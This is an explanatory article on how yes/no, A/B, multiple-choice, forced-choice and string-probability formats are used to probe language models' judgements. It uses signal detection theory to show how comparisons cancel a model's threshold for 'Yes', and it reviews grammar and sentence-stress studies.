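# Forced-choice completion and yes/no classification as behavioural probes of language models

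## The answer formats and what is read from them

A behavioural probe of a language model is a test that uses the model's answers to infer what it treats as true, acceptable or preferable. The item being tested may be a sentence, a moral dilemma or a proposed answer to a quiz question. The experimenter wants the model's judgement about the item but gets only a word, a letter or a probability, which may not reflect that judgement. For example, a model may answer "yes" mainly because "yes" is a common word after a question. Linguists use such probes to find out what grammar a model has learned, and researchers who alter a model's internals use them to find out what the alteration did. The probes use several question formats, which differ in what the prompt contains and in which numbers the experimenter reads afterwards.

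### From a prompt to a probability

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often with a space attached. Given a text, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model answers questions in the same way. The user's text, called the prompt, stops where an answer would begin, and an answer is a likely continuation because answers follow questions so often in the training data.

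The probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one for each token. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all tokens, so that P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the result: 0 for a certainty, and more negative the less likely the token. Take a toy model with only three tokens in its vocabulary:

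| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 0.705 | −0.349 |
| No | 2 | 0.260 | −1.349 |
| Maybe | 0 | 0.035 | −3.349 |

The logit difference between "Yes" and "No" is 3 − 2 = 1. The difference between their log-probabilities is also 1, because both probabilities have the same divisor, which cancels. "Yes" is therefore e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as "No", so the logit difference is the log-odds between the two answers. A logit on its own means much less, because adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the output, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

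When different measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. The same increase in a logit can raise a probability by very different amounts, depending on where the probability started. With only two possible answers, moving the logit difference from 0 to 2 takes the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, while moving it from 4 to 6 takes it from 98.2% to 99.8%. An experimenter who looked only at probabilities would call the second change negligible, even though the logit difference rose by 2 in both cases.

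Many answers have more than one token. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, score such an answer by adding up the log-probability of each token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. In the textbook's illustration, "all" has a log-probability of −0.82, and "the" has a log-probability of −0.26 (a probability of 0.77) when it follows "all". The string "all the" therefore has a log-probability of −1.08, or a probability of 0.34. Every further token lowers the total, so longer answers tend to score worse just because they are longer, and experimenters often normalise for length.

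### One item in five formats

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tests whether models have learned where the stress in a sentence belongs, with capitals standing for stress. Someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?" A reply that stresses SENATOR fits the question, and a reply that stresses BOOK is odd, although either sentence is fine on its own. Pasternak puts such pairs to models as a yes/no question, as an A/B question and as a comparison of string probabilities. The pair also fits a multiple-choice question and a forced-choice completion. With the instructions shortened, the five look like this:

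| Format | Prompt, up to the point where the model continues | What the experimenter scores | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Someone asks, "Who did Phil give a book to?" Is this reply acceptable: "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR"? Answer Yes or No. My answer is | "Yes" against "No" | Absolute |
| A/B question | Someone asks, "Who did Phil give a book to?" Which reply is better? A: Phil gave a BOOK to the senator. B: Phil gave a book to the SENATOR. My answer is | "A" against "B" | Relative |
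| Multiple-choice question | The same, with two more options. C: PHIL gave a book to the senator. D: Phil GAVE a book to the senator. My answer is | "A", "B", "C" and "D" | Relative |
| Forced-choice completion | The natural reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?" is "Phil gave a | "book to the SENATOR" against "BOOK to the senator" | Relative |
| String probability | Who did Phil give a book to? | One whole sentence against the other, each as the reply | Relative |

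A judgement is absolute if it concerns one item alone, and relative if it only ranks items against each other. A yes/no answer is an absolute judgement. It depends on how acceptable the reply is and on a threshold, which is how acceptable a reply must be before "Yes" becomes more likely than "No". A rating scale works similarly but has more levels. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) stops the prompt just before a number from 1 to 5, or from 1 to 9, and reads the probability of each number.

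An experimenter can still get a ranking from yes/no questions by comparing answer probabilities across prompts. Pasternak asks about each sentence of a pair in a separate prompt and adds the log-probabilities of the right answers, "Yes" for the good sentence and "No" for the odd one. The model gets the pair right if that sum exceeds the sum for the wrong answers.

The answer to an A/B question shows which of the two options the model judges better, but not whether it judges either to be good. A multiple-choice question has the same limit unless it includes an option like "none of these", which lets the model reject all the others. In both formats, a preference for a particular letter or position can also affect the result, which is why Pasternak runs each pair in both orders.

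A forced-choice completion can yield a ranking or an absolute judgement, depending on the continuations. In the table, the continuations are the endings of two rival replies, so the result is a ranking. But they can also be verdicts. Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" by stopping the prompt after "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and comparing the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". This gives an absolute judgement of a single sentence. Such a completion is close to a yes/no question with other words for "yes" and "no", and it still has a threshold even though the prompt isn't phrased as a question.

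Experimenters measure string probability without asking the model about acceptability. They give it the context and look up how likely each sentence is to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, distinguish this direct measurement from what they call metalinguistic prompting, where the model has to process a question about language before it can answer. A single string's probability is hard to interpret, since it falls with length and with rare words. Experimenters therefore compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one targeted respect, so that most of the irrelevant influences are equal on both sides. The completion in the table closely resembles this comparison, except that the phrase "the natural reply" puts the criterion into the prompt.

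### Two procedures under the name "forced choice"

Pasternak uses "forced choice" for the A/B question. Katz uses it by analogy for a different procedure, in which the experimenter fixes a set of continuations and ignores every other token. Readers therefore have to check which procedure the term refers to in a given paper.

In one format, the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a label. In the other, the experimenter scores each option as a continuation, and the prompt need not contain any of them. In work on benchmarks, *Models Know Models Best* (2026) calls these symbol-based and cloze-style evaluation, while Qian and colleagues call them multiple-choice and cloze formulations ("cloze" is the old name for a fill-in-the-gap test). They also add a hybrid, which lists the options without labels and then scores their full text.

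When the model answers with a letter label, the probability of the letter stands in for the probability of the answer, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) puts it. This works only if the model can connect the letter to the text beside it. The same paper's main criticism of scoring continuations is that it mixes up how likely a text is as the answer with how likely it is as language, so a correct answer in unusual wording can lose to a wrong one in common wording. Continuation scoring also has no good way to handle "none of the above", according to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, because those words mean nothing when the other options are absent.

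Pasternak suggests that printing the two sentences side by side in the prompt makes it clearer what the comparison is about, and that a sentence printed there is not penalised for being something the model would rarely write.

A prompt that stops mid-sentence like a completion can still be a labelled-choice question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, alter a model's internal state more strongly at one of two numbered sentences, end the prompt with "The sentence with the stronger injected thought is SENTENCE", and compare the logits of "1" and "2". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the same frame. Because both options already appear in the prompt and the experimenter scores a label, this format is open to the same biases as an A/B question. A template in Jurafsky and Martin similarly lists "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" and ends on an open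 bracket, so the next token is almost certain to be P or N.

### Interventions

An intervention is a deliberate change to the prompt, the model's activations or its weights, made to measure how the answer changes. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text. Weights are the numbers set during training, which stay the same from one text to the next.

Steering adds a vector to the activations at some layer while the model runs. Hahami and colleagues multiply the vector by a coefficient, α, which sets the strength of the steering.

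Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter saves activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", copies some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and measures how much the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights. Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, on instructions paired with suitable responses.

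For all three, the natural measure is the change in the logit difference between the answers, because counting which answer wins is cruder. In the yes/no test that Hahami and colleagues ran, the logit of "YES" minus that of "NO" was −3.96 before any steering, which makes "NO" about 52 times as probable. A shift of 3 towards "YES" would be large, but "NO" would still win, so the count would miss the shift. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports the same kind of coarseness in a test where a model selects extraverted or introverted statements. As the steering strength rose smoothly, the share of extraverted selections changed in steps, at unevenly spaced points.

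The format can decide what an intervention appears to have done. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compressed the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 16 bits to 4. They tested it before and after on the same 2,000 items, each offering a correct and a false answer:

| How they scored the answers | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
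|---|---|
| As continuations, average log-probability | +9.8 |
| As continuations, summed log-probability | +0.8 (not significant) |
| By letter, options in the original order | −13.6 |
| By letter, average of two orders | −7.3 |

The compression was identical in all four rows. This is a hard case because the study covers only models below two billion parameters, which often score near chance and often cannot handle lettered options. But the disagreement recurs across the study. The two kinds of scoring gave estimates of the compression's effect that correlated at 0.10, although a correlation of about 0.77 was possible given the measurement noise.

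### Why experimenters read short answers

Katz gives three arguments against relying on text that the model writes freely. First, generating text takes more computation. Even a brief chain of reasoning takes 50 to 100 tokens, each needing its own run of the network, whereas one run is enough to read the logits of "True" and "False". Second, the model's written explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact. Third, a written answer discards the model's uncertainty, since a model that gives an answer 51% probability and one that gives it 99% can produce the same word. *OLMES* adds that answers chosen from fixed options are easy to mark, and that small base models tend to give less useful signals on tasks that require them to generate text.

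In intervention studies, the strongest reason to read logits is probably that they reflect the model's uncertainty, because a small intervention shifts the logit difference even when it is too weak to change any word in the answer.

Short formats also have drawbacks. Katz rescales the probabilities of the permitted answers so that they add up to 1, and the result no longer shows how much probability the model gave to other tokens. In the toy example, this raises "Yes" from 0.705 to 0.731, which is harmless. But if "Yes" and "No" had held only 2% of the probability between them, the rescaled figure could be the same even though the model was very unlikely to give either answer.

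The other difficulty is that some closed services restrict access to probabilities. Hu and Levy regret the move to such services, and some tests have to work around it. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, scores continuations for base models but has instruction-tuned models, including most proprietary ones, write out an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. Results from the two procedures are not necessarily interchangeable. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier findings that the letter to which a model gives the highest probability as the first token can differ from the answer it goes on to write.

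## The threshold in a yes/no answer and how a comparison cancels it

Whether a model answers "Yes" depends on how acceptable it judges the item to be and on its threshold for answering "Yes". Similarly, a person who reports hearing a faint tone on most trials may have good hearing or may just tend to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Engineers first used it to describe how well an observer can tell a signal from noise, and psychologists later applied it to perception and memory. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, use it to study people's judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable. This extension is reasonable if acceptability, like brightness or loudness, is a percept that the experimenter can access only through the person's report, as Schütze and Sprouse (2011) assume.

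### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each sentence gives the reader an impression whose strength is a number x. Sentences of the same kind vary in x, because an implausible event, a rare word or a misreading can make a good sentence seem worse. The values for acceptable sentences form a bell curve, and the values for unacceptable sentences form an overlapping one centred on a lower value. The reader says "yes" when x is above a threshold, also called the criterion.

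Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion's location, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the curves. A strict reader has a positive c and a lenient one has a negative c. To estimate both numbers, the experimenter needs the hit rate H, which is the share of acceptable sentences that the reader accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of unacceptable sentences that the reader accepts:

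d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0. In Huang and Ferreira's example, a participant accepts 20 of 25 acceptable sentences and 10 of 25 unacceptable ones. H is 0.8 and F is 0.4, which gives d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095 and c = −0.294. The participant can tell the two kinds apart moderately well and leans towards "yes". Accuracy, which is 35 out of 50 or 70%, does not separate that ability from the lean towards "yes".

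### Accuracy in the two formats

Suppose that both curves have a standard deviation of 1, which is the equal-variance assumption, and put their centres at −d′/2 and +d′/2. Let Φ(a) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. The reader accepts an acceptable sentence with probability Φ(d′/2 − c) and rejects an unacceptable one with probability Φ(d′/2 + c). If the test has equal numbers of each, the accuracy is the average:

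yes/no accuracy = ½ [Φ(d′/2 − c) + Φ(d′/2 + c)]

This is highest when c = 0, where it equals Φ(d′/2).

Psychologists developed forced choice because people can change how readily they report a stimulus, and so look more or less sensitive than they are without the experimenter knowing, as a teaching page from Hanover College explains. Instead of asking whether a tone occurred, the experimenter asks in which of two intervals it occurred. With sentences, the reader sees an acceptable and an unacceptable one and picks the better. The choice is right whenever the acceptable sentence has the larger x. The difference between the two values has a mean of d′ and, if their noise is independent, a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Its standard deviation is √2, so:

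forced-choice accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

The criterion has dropped out of the formula. For d′ = 1, the two formats compare as follows:

| Criterion, c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Yes/no accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unbiased) | 69% | 31% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 67% | 76% |
| 1 (strict) | 31% | 7% | 62% | 76% |
| −1 (lenient) | 93% | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 2 (very strict) | 7% | 1% | 53% | 76% |

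Discrimination is equally good in all five rows. A reader with a very strict criterion scores 53% and appears to be guessing, but would pick the right sentence of a pair about three times in four.

The gap between 69% and 76% exists because a forced-choice trial supplies two sentences and a yes/no trial only one, not because of bias. The gap can be wider when the two sentences differ in a single word. They then share most of their noise, since an odd topic or a rare name affects both, and the shared part cancels in the difference. If the noise in the two correlates at 0.5, the variance of the difference falls from 2 to 1 and forced-choice accuracy rises to Φ(1), or 84%.

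### Which task works best with people

Experiments on human acceptability judgements mostly support this. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) drew 150 pairs of sentence types at random from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Each pair consisted of a type that the published article marked as bad and a better control. They tested the pairs on 936 people using forced choice, a seven-point rating scale and magnitude estimation, in which people rate each sentence relative to a reference sentence. They analysed 148 of the pairs, allowing for differences between people and between sentences, and found the predicted effect in 140 (95%) with forced choice, 130 (88%) with the rating scale and 127 (86%) with magnitude estimation.

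That comparison had no yes/no task. Sprouse and Almeida (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, added one and estimated each task's statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference. They resampled their data to simulate experiments with 5 to 100 participants across 50 effect sizes. Forced choice had the most power overall, yes/no questions usually had the least, and the two rating tasks were in between. Yes/no questions have less power partly because two sentences on the same side of the criterion tend to get the same answer, however much they differ in acceptability.

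Unlike a yes/no question, forced choice both shows the two sentences together and makes the participant choose between them. Marty, Chemla and Sprouse (2020), in *The effect of three basic task features on the sensitivity of acceptability*, varied such features separately, using six new experiments and four earlier ones. Showing related sentences together gave a clear advantage whatever response scale they used. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the joint presentation, which an experimenter can keep while asking participants to rate each sentence instead of choosing one.

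The ranking of tasks changes when the aim is to place many sentences on one scale. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, tested how well each measure reproduced its scores for individual sentences when repeated with the same people and with different people. Rating scales and a method that infers a scale from choices between random pairs of sentences did best, and both needed fewer participants than the other measures. This doesn't conflict with the results on power, because Sprouse and Almeida asked whether an experiment can detect a difference within a pair chosen in advance, while Langsford and colleagues asked how reliably it places each sentence on the scale.

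People who rate items over a long session may adjust their internal standard to the items they have already seen. The conference abstract *Rating or comparing?* points out that choosing between two items needs no such standard. A language model that gets each item in a fresh prompt has no earlier items to adjust to, but worked examples in the prompt could plausibly move its threshold in a similar way.

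### The threshold in a language model

With a person, the experimenter sees only "yes" or "no" and has to estimate the criterion from many trials. With a model, the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are available for each item. A simple account treats them as a sum:

L(x) = j(x) + t

L(x) is the log-odds for item x, j(x) is the model's judgement of that item, and t is the threshold's contribution, which is the same for every item. A strict threshold makes t negative, so t corresponds to −c. Noise also means something slightly different here, because a model's logits for a fixed prompt are essentially fixed. The spread that d′ measures comes from differences between items and wordings, not between trials.

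We can't split a single value of L into its two parts. The −3.96 that Hahami and colleagues measured before any steering could reflect a firm judgement that nobody had altered the model's activations, a strict threshold for "YES", or both.

The same ambiguity affects interventions. Take the SENATOR and BOOK replies to "Who did Phil give a book to?", and suppose that the judgements are 2 and −1 and that t = −3. The table shows the log-odds of "Yes" before an intervention and after three different ones:

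| | Before | Threshold term up by 3 | Judgement of SENATOR up by 3 | Both judgements up by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENATOR reply | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BOOK reply | −4 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Difference | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

In all three cases, an experimenter who asks only about the SENATOR reply sees the answer change from "No" to "Yes" and the probability of "Yes" rise from 27% to 88% (counting only those two answers). Scoring accuracy on both replies doesn't solve the problem. Before the intervention, the model answers "No" to both and gets one right. After the threshold shift, it answers "Yes" to the good reply and "No" to the odd one, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100% although it has learned nothing about stress.

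Subtracting one set of log-odds from the other removes the threshold, because (j₁ + t) − (j₂ + t) = j₁ − j₂. The difference stays at 3 when only the threshold moves and rises to 6 when the judgement of the SENATOR reply changes. Pasternak's scoring of yes/no questions also removes the threshold, because it amounts to requiring that L for the good sentence exceed L for the odd one. Two yes/no questions in separate prompts can therefore provide a comparison without an A/B question, provided that the experimenter keeps the log-odds and not just the yes/no answers.

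In an A/B question the model makes the comparison itself. If it does so by the same subtraction, the log-odds of choosing the first option are j₁ − j₂ + b, where b is any pull towards a letter or position. The formula has no threshold for saying "Yes" because "Yes" is not one of the answers. But it is a hypothesis about how the model compares two options, whereas subtracting two measured log-odds is only arithmetic. Langsford and colleagues worry that when people compare two similar sentences, the contrast may draw their attention to a detail they would pass over in either sentence alone. If the same is true of models, j in an A/B question is not quite the same quantity as j in a yes/no question, and the two formats could disagree even without any bias.

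### What a comparison costs

In the last column of the table, the intervention makes the model judge both replies more acceptable, and every number is the same as for a threshold shift. The comparison therefore cancels a real change of judgement as well as a shift in threshold. This doesn't matter if the claim is that steering helps the model tell good replies from odd ones. But if the claim is that steering makes the model more permissive, so that it finds both lying and stealing more acceptable than before, the uniform rise is the whole effect, and asking which of the two is worse will miss it. The experimenter then needs an absolute question, together with control questions whose answers should stay the same if only the model's view of lying and stealing has changed.

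A comparison also produces a winner when the model would accept or reject both options. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of Romanian sentence pairs for testing language models, gives an example from human data. For each item, at least 50 native speakers picked the more natural sentence. In most items one sentence was meant to be ungrammatical, and participants chose the other one in 96% of trials. In 20 items both sentences were meant to be grammatical, with one merely more natural, and participants agreed with the expected choice 97.1% of the time on average. Someone who saw only these percentages could not tell which pairs contained an ungrammatical sentence. For a further 6,000 pairs, annotators could also answer that both sentences were correct or that neither was, and they marked a preferred sentence when both were correct, so these annotations record absolute judgements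 as well as comparisons.

An A/B question has no threshold for "Yes", but the term b remains, so an intervention that raises the logit of "A" will look like a new preference for whichever option is labelled A. Running each pair in both orders cancels b for the same reason that subtraction cancels t, and each method works only if the pull toward the answer token is equal in both prompts.

### When the shift is not equal

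The cancellation works only if t adds the same amount to the log-odds of both items. Suppose an intervention raises the log-odds of "Yes" by 3 for the SENATOR reply and by 1 for the BOOK reply, with no change in either judgement. The difference goes from 3 to 5, and the extra 2 is indistinguishable from a changed judgement. Unequal shifts are more likely when the two items differ in length, topic or tone, since a steering vector can interact with any of these. Minimal pairs reduce the risk but don't remove it.

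An intervention may also multiply the log-odds instead of adding to them, for instance by making the model more decisive about everything. If all the log-odds double, the difference between the two items grows from 3 to 6, the same as in the column where the judgement of the SENATOR reply really changed. But multiplying by a positive number can't turn a preference for one reply into a preference for the other, so a reversal is stronger evidence of a changed judgement than a wider gap.

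Additivity can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong scale. A threshold shift of 3 in log-odds raises the probability of "Yes" from 27% to 88% for the SENATOR reply and from 2% to 27% for the BOOK reply. The gap in probability grows from 25 to 61 percentage points, while the gap in log-odds stays at 3. An experimenter who subtracts probabilities would report that the model had become much better at telling the replies apart.

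Plotting each item's log-odds after the intervention against its log-odds before gives a rough check of whether the shift is equal for all items. If it is, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. A different slope suggests that the intervention rescaled the answers, and scatter around the line means that it affected some items more than others. Even if every point lies on a line with a slope of 1, the plot doesn't show whether the threshold moved or the model came to judge every item more favourably.

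## Choosing a format: what tests of language knowledge show

Grammar tests are well suited to comparing answer formats because linguists have large collections of minimal pairs, and an experimenter can present the same pair to a model in several formats. The results show in which format the model identifies the grammatical sentence most often, and whether its answers agree across formats.

### Asking a model and measuring it

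Hu and Levy made such a comparison with six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned family with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. In each of four tasks, they compared a direct reading of probabilities with three differently worded prompts.

| Task | Items | Direct measurement | One of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 factual sentences, 222 news openings | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | "What word is most likely to come next?" |
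| Compare two words | 395 pairs | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | The same question, naming both words |
| Judge one sentence | 735 pairs | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same | "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" |

The direct measurement nearly always did best. Hu and Levy also compared, item by item, how strongly the prompts and the direct measurement favoured the right answer. The two correlated less as the task became less like predicting the next word, and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer. They concluded that a model's failure on a prompt can't establish that it lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge.

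Every model that performed above chance was more accurate when it compared two sentences than when it judged each alone. Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Hu and Levy counted a yes/no answer as right only if "Yes" was more probable than "No" for the good sentence, or less probable for the bad one. A strict or lenient threshold for answering "Yes" lowers that score but doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison also has the advantage of showing the model both sentences at once, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

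### The dispute over "yes"

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three versions of GPT-3 whether 80 English sentences, covering eight grammatical phenomena, were grammatically correct. According to the summary in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), accuracy was above chance but low, and higher on grammatical sentences than on ungrammatical ones. Unlike the human controls, the models often changed their answer to the same sentence and leaned towards "yes".

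Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the same materials. They first wrote a second version of each sentence that differed only in the targeted feature, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two versions. The models now chose the grammatical sentence in all or nearly all pairs, except for centre embedding (one clause nested inside another), where people scored only 47.1%. They then gave four models the exact prompt given to the human participants, which asks for "C" if the sentence is correct and "N" if it is not. Only text-davinci-002 still leaned towards acceptance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants.

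The most informative case is text-davinci-003. Its bias towards accepting sentences disappeared with the new prompt, but its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it assigned the right sentence a higher string probability in most pairs. A lenient threshold therefore can't fully explain its wrong answers. The new prompt changed the wording and also replaced an open-ended answer with two fixed letters, so we can't tell which change removed the bias.

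Some of the models' apparent errors may also come from the answer key. Dentella and colleagues counted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of human participants accepted them. In a related dispute, an earlier study had stipulated the right answers for seven sentences without reporting human judgements. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) collected those judgements. People disagreed with the stipulated answer on six of the sentences and agreed with the classifications of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on five.

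Critics of the minimal-pair method replied that people can judge a sentence without a partner. If string probability reflects grammar, they argued, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why there may be no useful cut-off even if a model has learned the grammar. In their account, a speaker starts with a message m and puts it into words, with a small probability ε of making an error. If there are K possible errors, the probabilities of the correct sentence and of a version with one particular error are roughly:

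P(correct) ≈ P(m) (1 − ε)

P(one error) ≈ P(m) (1 − ε) ε / K

The ratio of the two is K/ε, so the probability of the message cancels within a pair, but not between sentences with different messages. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" simply because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing, the scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences less well. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, never exceeded 0.75 across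 five ways of turning probabilities into scores. The best of the five came close to the 80% for pairs, but raw probability did worse than the two scores that average over sentence length. An experimenter can therefore learn little from string probability alone about whether a model treats a particular sentence as acceptable.

### The extra work in answering a question

Developmental psychologists know that a child can fail a test without lacking the ability it is meant to measure, for example because the child doesn't understand the question. They call such obstacles task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that these demands would hurt small models more than large ones. They tested 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in four domains:

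| Domain | Lower demands | Higher demands |
|---|---|---|
| Digit analogies | Score supplied answers as continuations | Write the answer |
| Trick arithmetic problems | Score supplied answers as continuations | Write the answer |
| Word prediction | Read the probability of the last word | Ask which word comes next |
| Grammar | Compare string probabilities | Ask which of two numbered sentences is more correct |

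The gap between the two methods generally shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the trick problems, where larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer. Two model families, Pythia and OLMo, stayed near chance on the grammar question at every size tested. Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested analogies and word prediction at ten stages in the training of one OLMo model, and in both tasks the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier.

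With larger models, the ranking of the methods by accuracy can reverse. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs. They compared string probability with eight prompts, five that showed both sentences of a pair and three that showed one. String probability was more accurate than the prompts in models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in models of 70 billion or more.

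### Sentence stress

Pasternak looked for the same reversal in sentences whose meaning depends on stress, which standard grammar tests leave out. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Both sentences are grammatical, so the model has to use the context to choose between them. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, covering six kinds of sentence, and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He gave the 2,256 pairs to 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. He used two wordings for the A/B questions and two for the yes/no questions.

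In a second experiment, he replaced the familiar markers with ten random strings of symbols, as in "Lucy only `$:#swam#:$` yesterday". Models are unlikely to have seen these strings used to mark stress.

| | Familiar markers | Invented markers |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | Above chance in all 17 models, and the best format for small ones | Still above chance in all 17, with larger losses than the A/B question |
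| A/B question | Weak in small models, up to 95.3% in Gemma 4 31B | Smaller losses than string probability |
| Yes/no question | Generally the weakest format | About chance |
| Cases where the A/B question significantly beat string probability, out of 34 combinations of model and wording | 5 | 12 |

The three best results with familiar markers all came from A/B questions. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% and 91.7% on the two wordings, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 91.3% on one wording. Pasternak also tested every pair without its context. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, so some pairs contain clues to the right answer, but these models scored much higher with the context.

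The A/B question lost less with invented markers, even in a regression that allowed for each starting score. The adjustment was needed because string probability often started from a higher score and so had further to fall. Pasternak attributes the difference to models rarely producing stress markers unprompted, which distorts the probabilities of sentences that contain them. An A/B question avoids this because the markers are already in the prompt.

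This explanation works only if a model's bias against writing markers depends on where the marker goes, because both sentences in a pair contain a marker and an equal bias would cancel out. For example, a model might be less likely to put bold tags around "green" than around "shirt". That seems plausible, but Pasternak's experiments don't test it directly.

Unusual text also complicates a result in *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026), which tests whether models understand what a construction implies. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder. The models' scores fell substantially when invented words replaced ordinary ones, which Oba and Sugawara take as a sign of limited understanding. But they scored the open models by probability, so some of the fall may come from the format. Asking the models about the same unusual sentences, as in Pasternak's method,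 would help to separate the effect of format from limited understanding. The comparison with GPT-5 has a similar problem, because Oba and Sugawara had to prompt that model but read probabilities from the others.

### Why the yes/no questions did badly

Pasternak's scoring rule compares the log-odds of "Yes" for the two sentences in each pair, so a fixed threshold cancels out and does not explain the poor yes/no results. A model that answered "No" to all 282 good sentences could still score 100% if its "No" was always weaker for the good sentence than for the odd one.

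The statistical advantage of using two sentences instead of one doesn't explain the result either, because Pasternak's yes/no score also uses two.

One remaining explanation is that the yes/no prompt presents each sentence alone. With only "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" in the prompt, nothing indicates that the question is about stress, and "Yes" is a reasonable answer if "acceptable" is taken to mean "grammatical". The A/B prompt shows two sentences that differ only in stress, which makes the criterion clear. This explanation would fit Marty and colleagues' finding that people discriminate better when they see related sentences together.

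Song and colleagues provide some indirect support. They also scored their single-sentence questions by the difference between the two sentences in each pair, and all 21 models performed above chance with every prompt. A reader can find the error in most of their ungrammatical sentences without seeing the other sentence in the pair, whereas Pasternak's odd sentences are odd only in context. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different models and prompts.

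The wording may also be a cause, since Pasternak tried only two yes/no prompts and acknowledges that others might work better. A third possibility is that the threshold varies from sentence to sentence, so subtraction removes only the part that both sentences share. An experimenter could test the first explanation by showing both sentences and asking a yes/no question about one of them. If accuracy rose to the level of the A/B question, the missing comparison would be the likely cause.

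### Whether the formats measure the same knowledge

Two formats can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's κ of about 0.25 between prompts and string probabilities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

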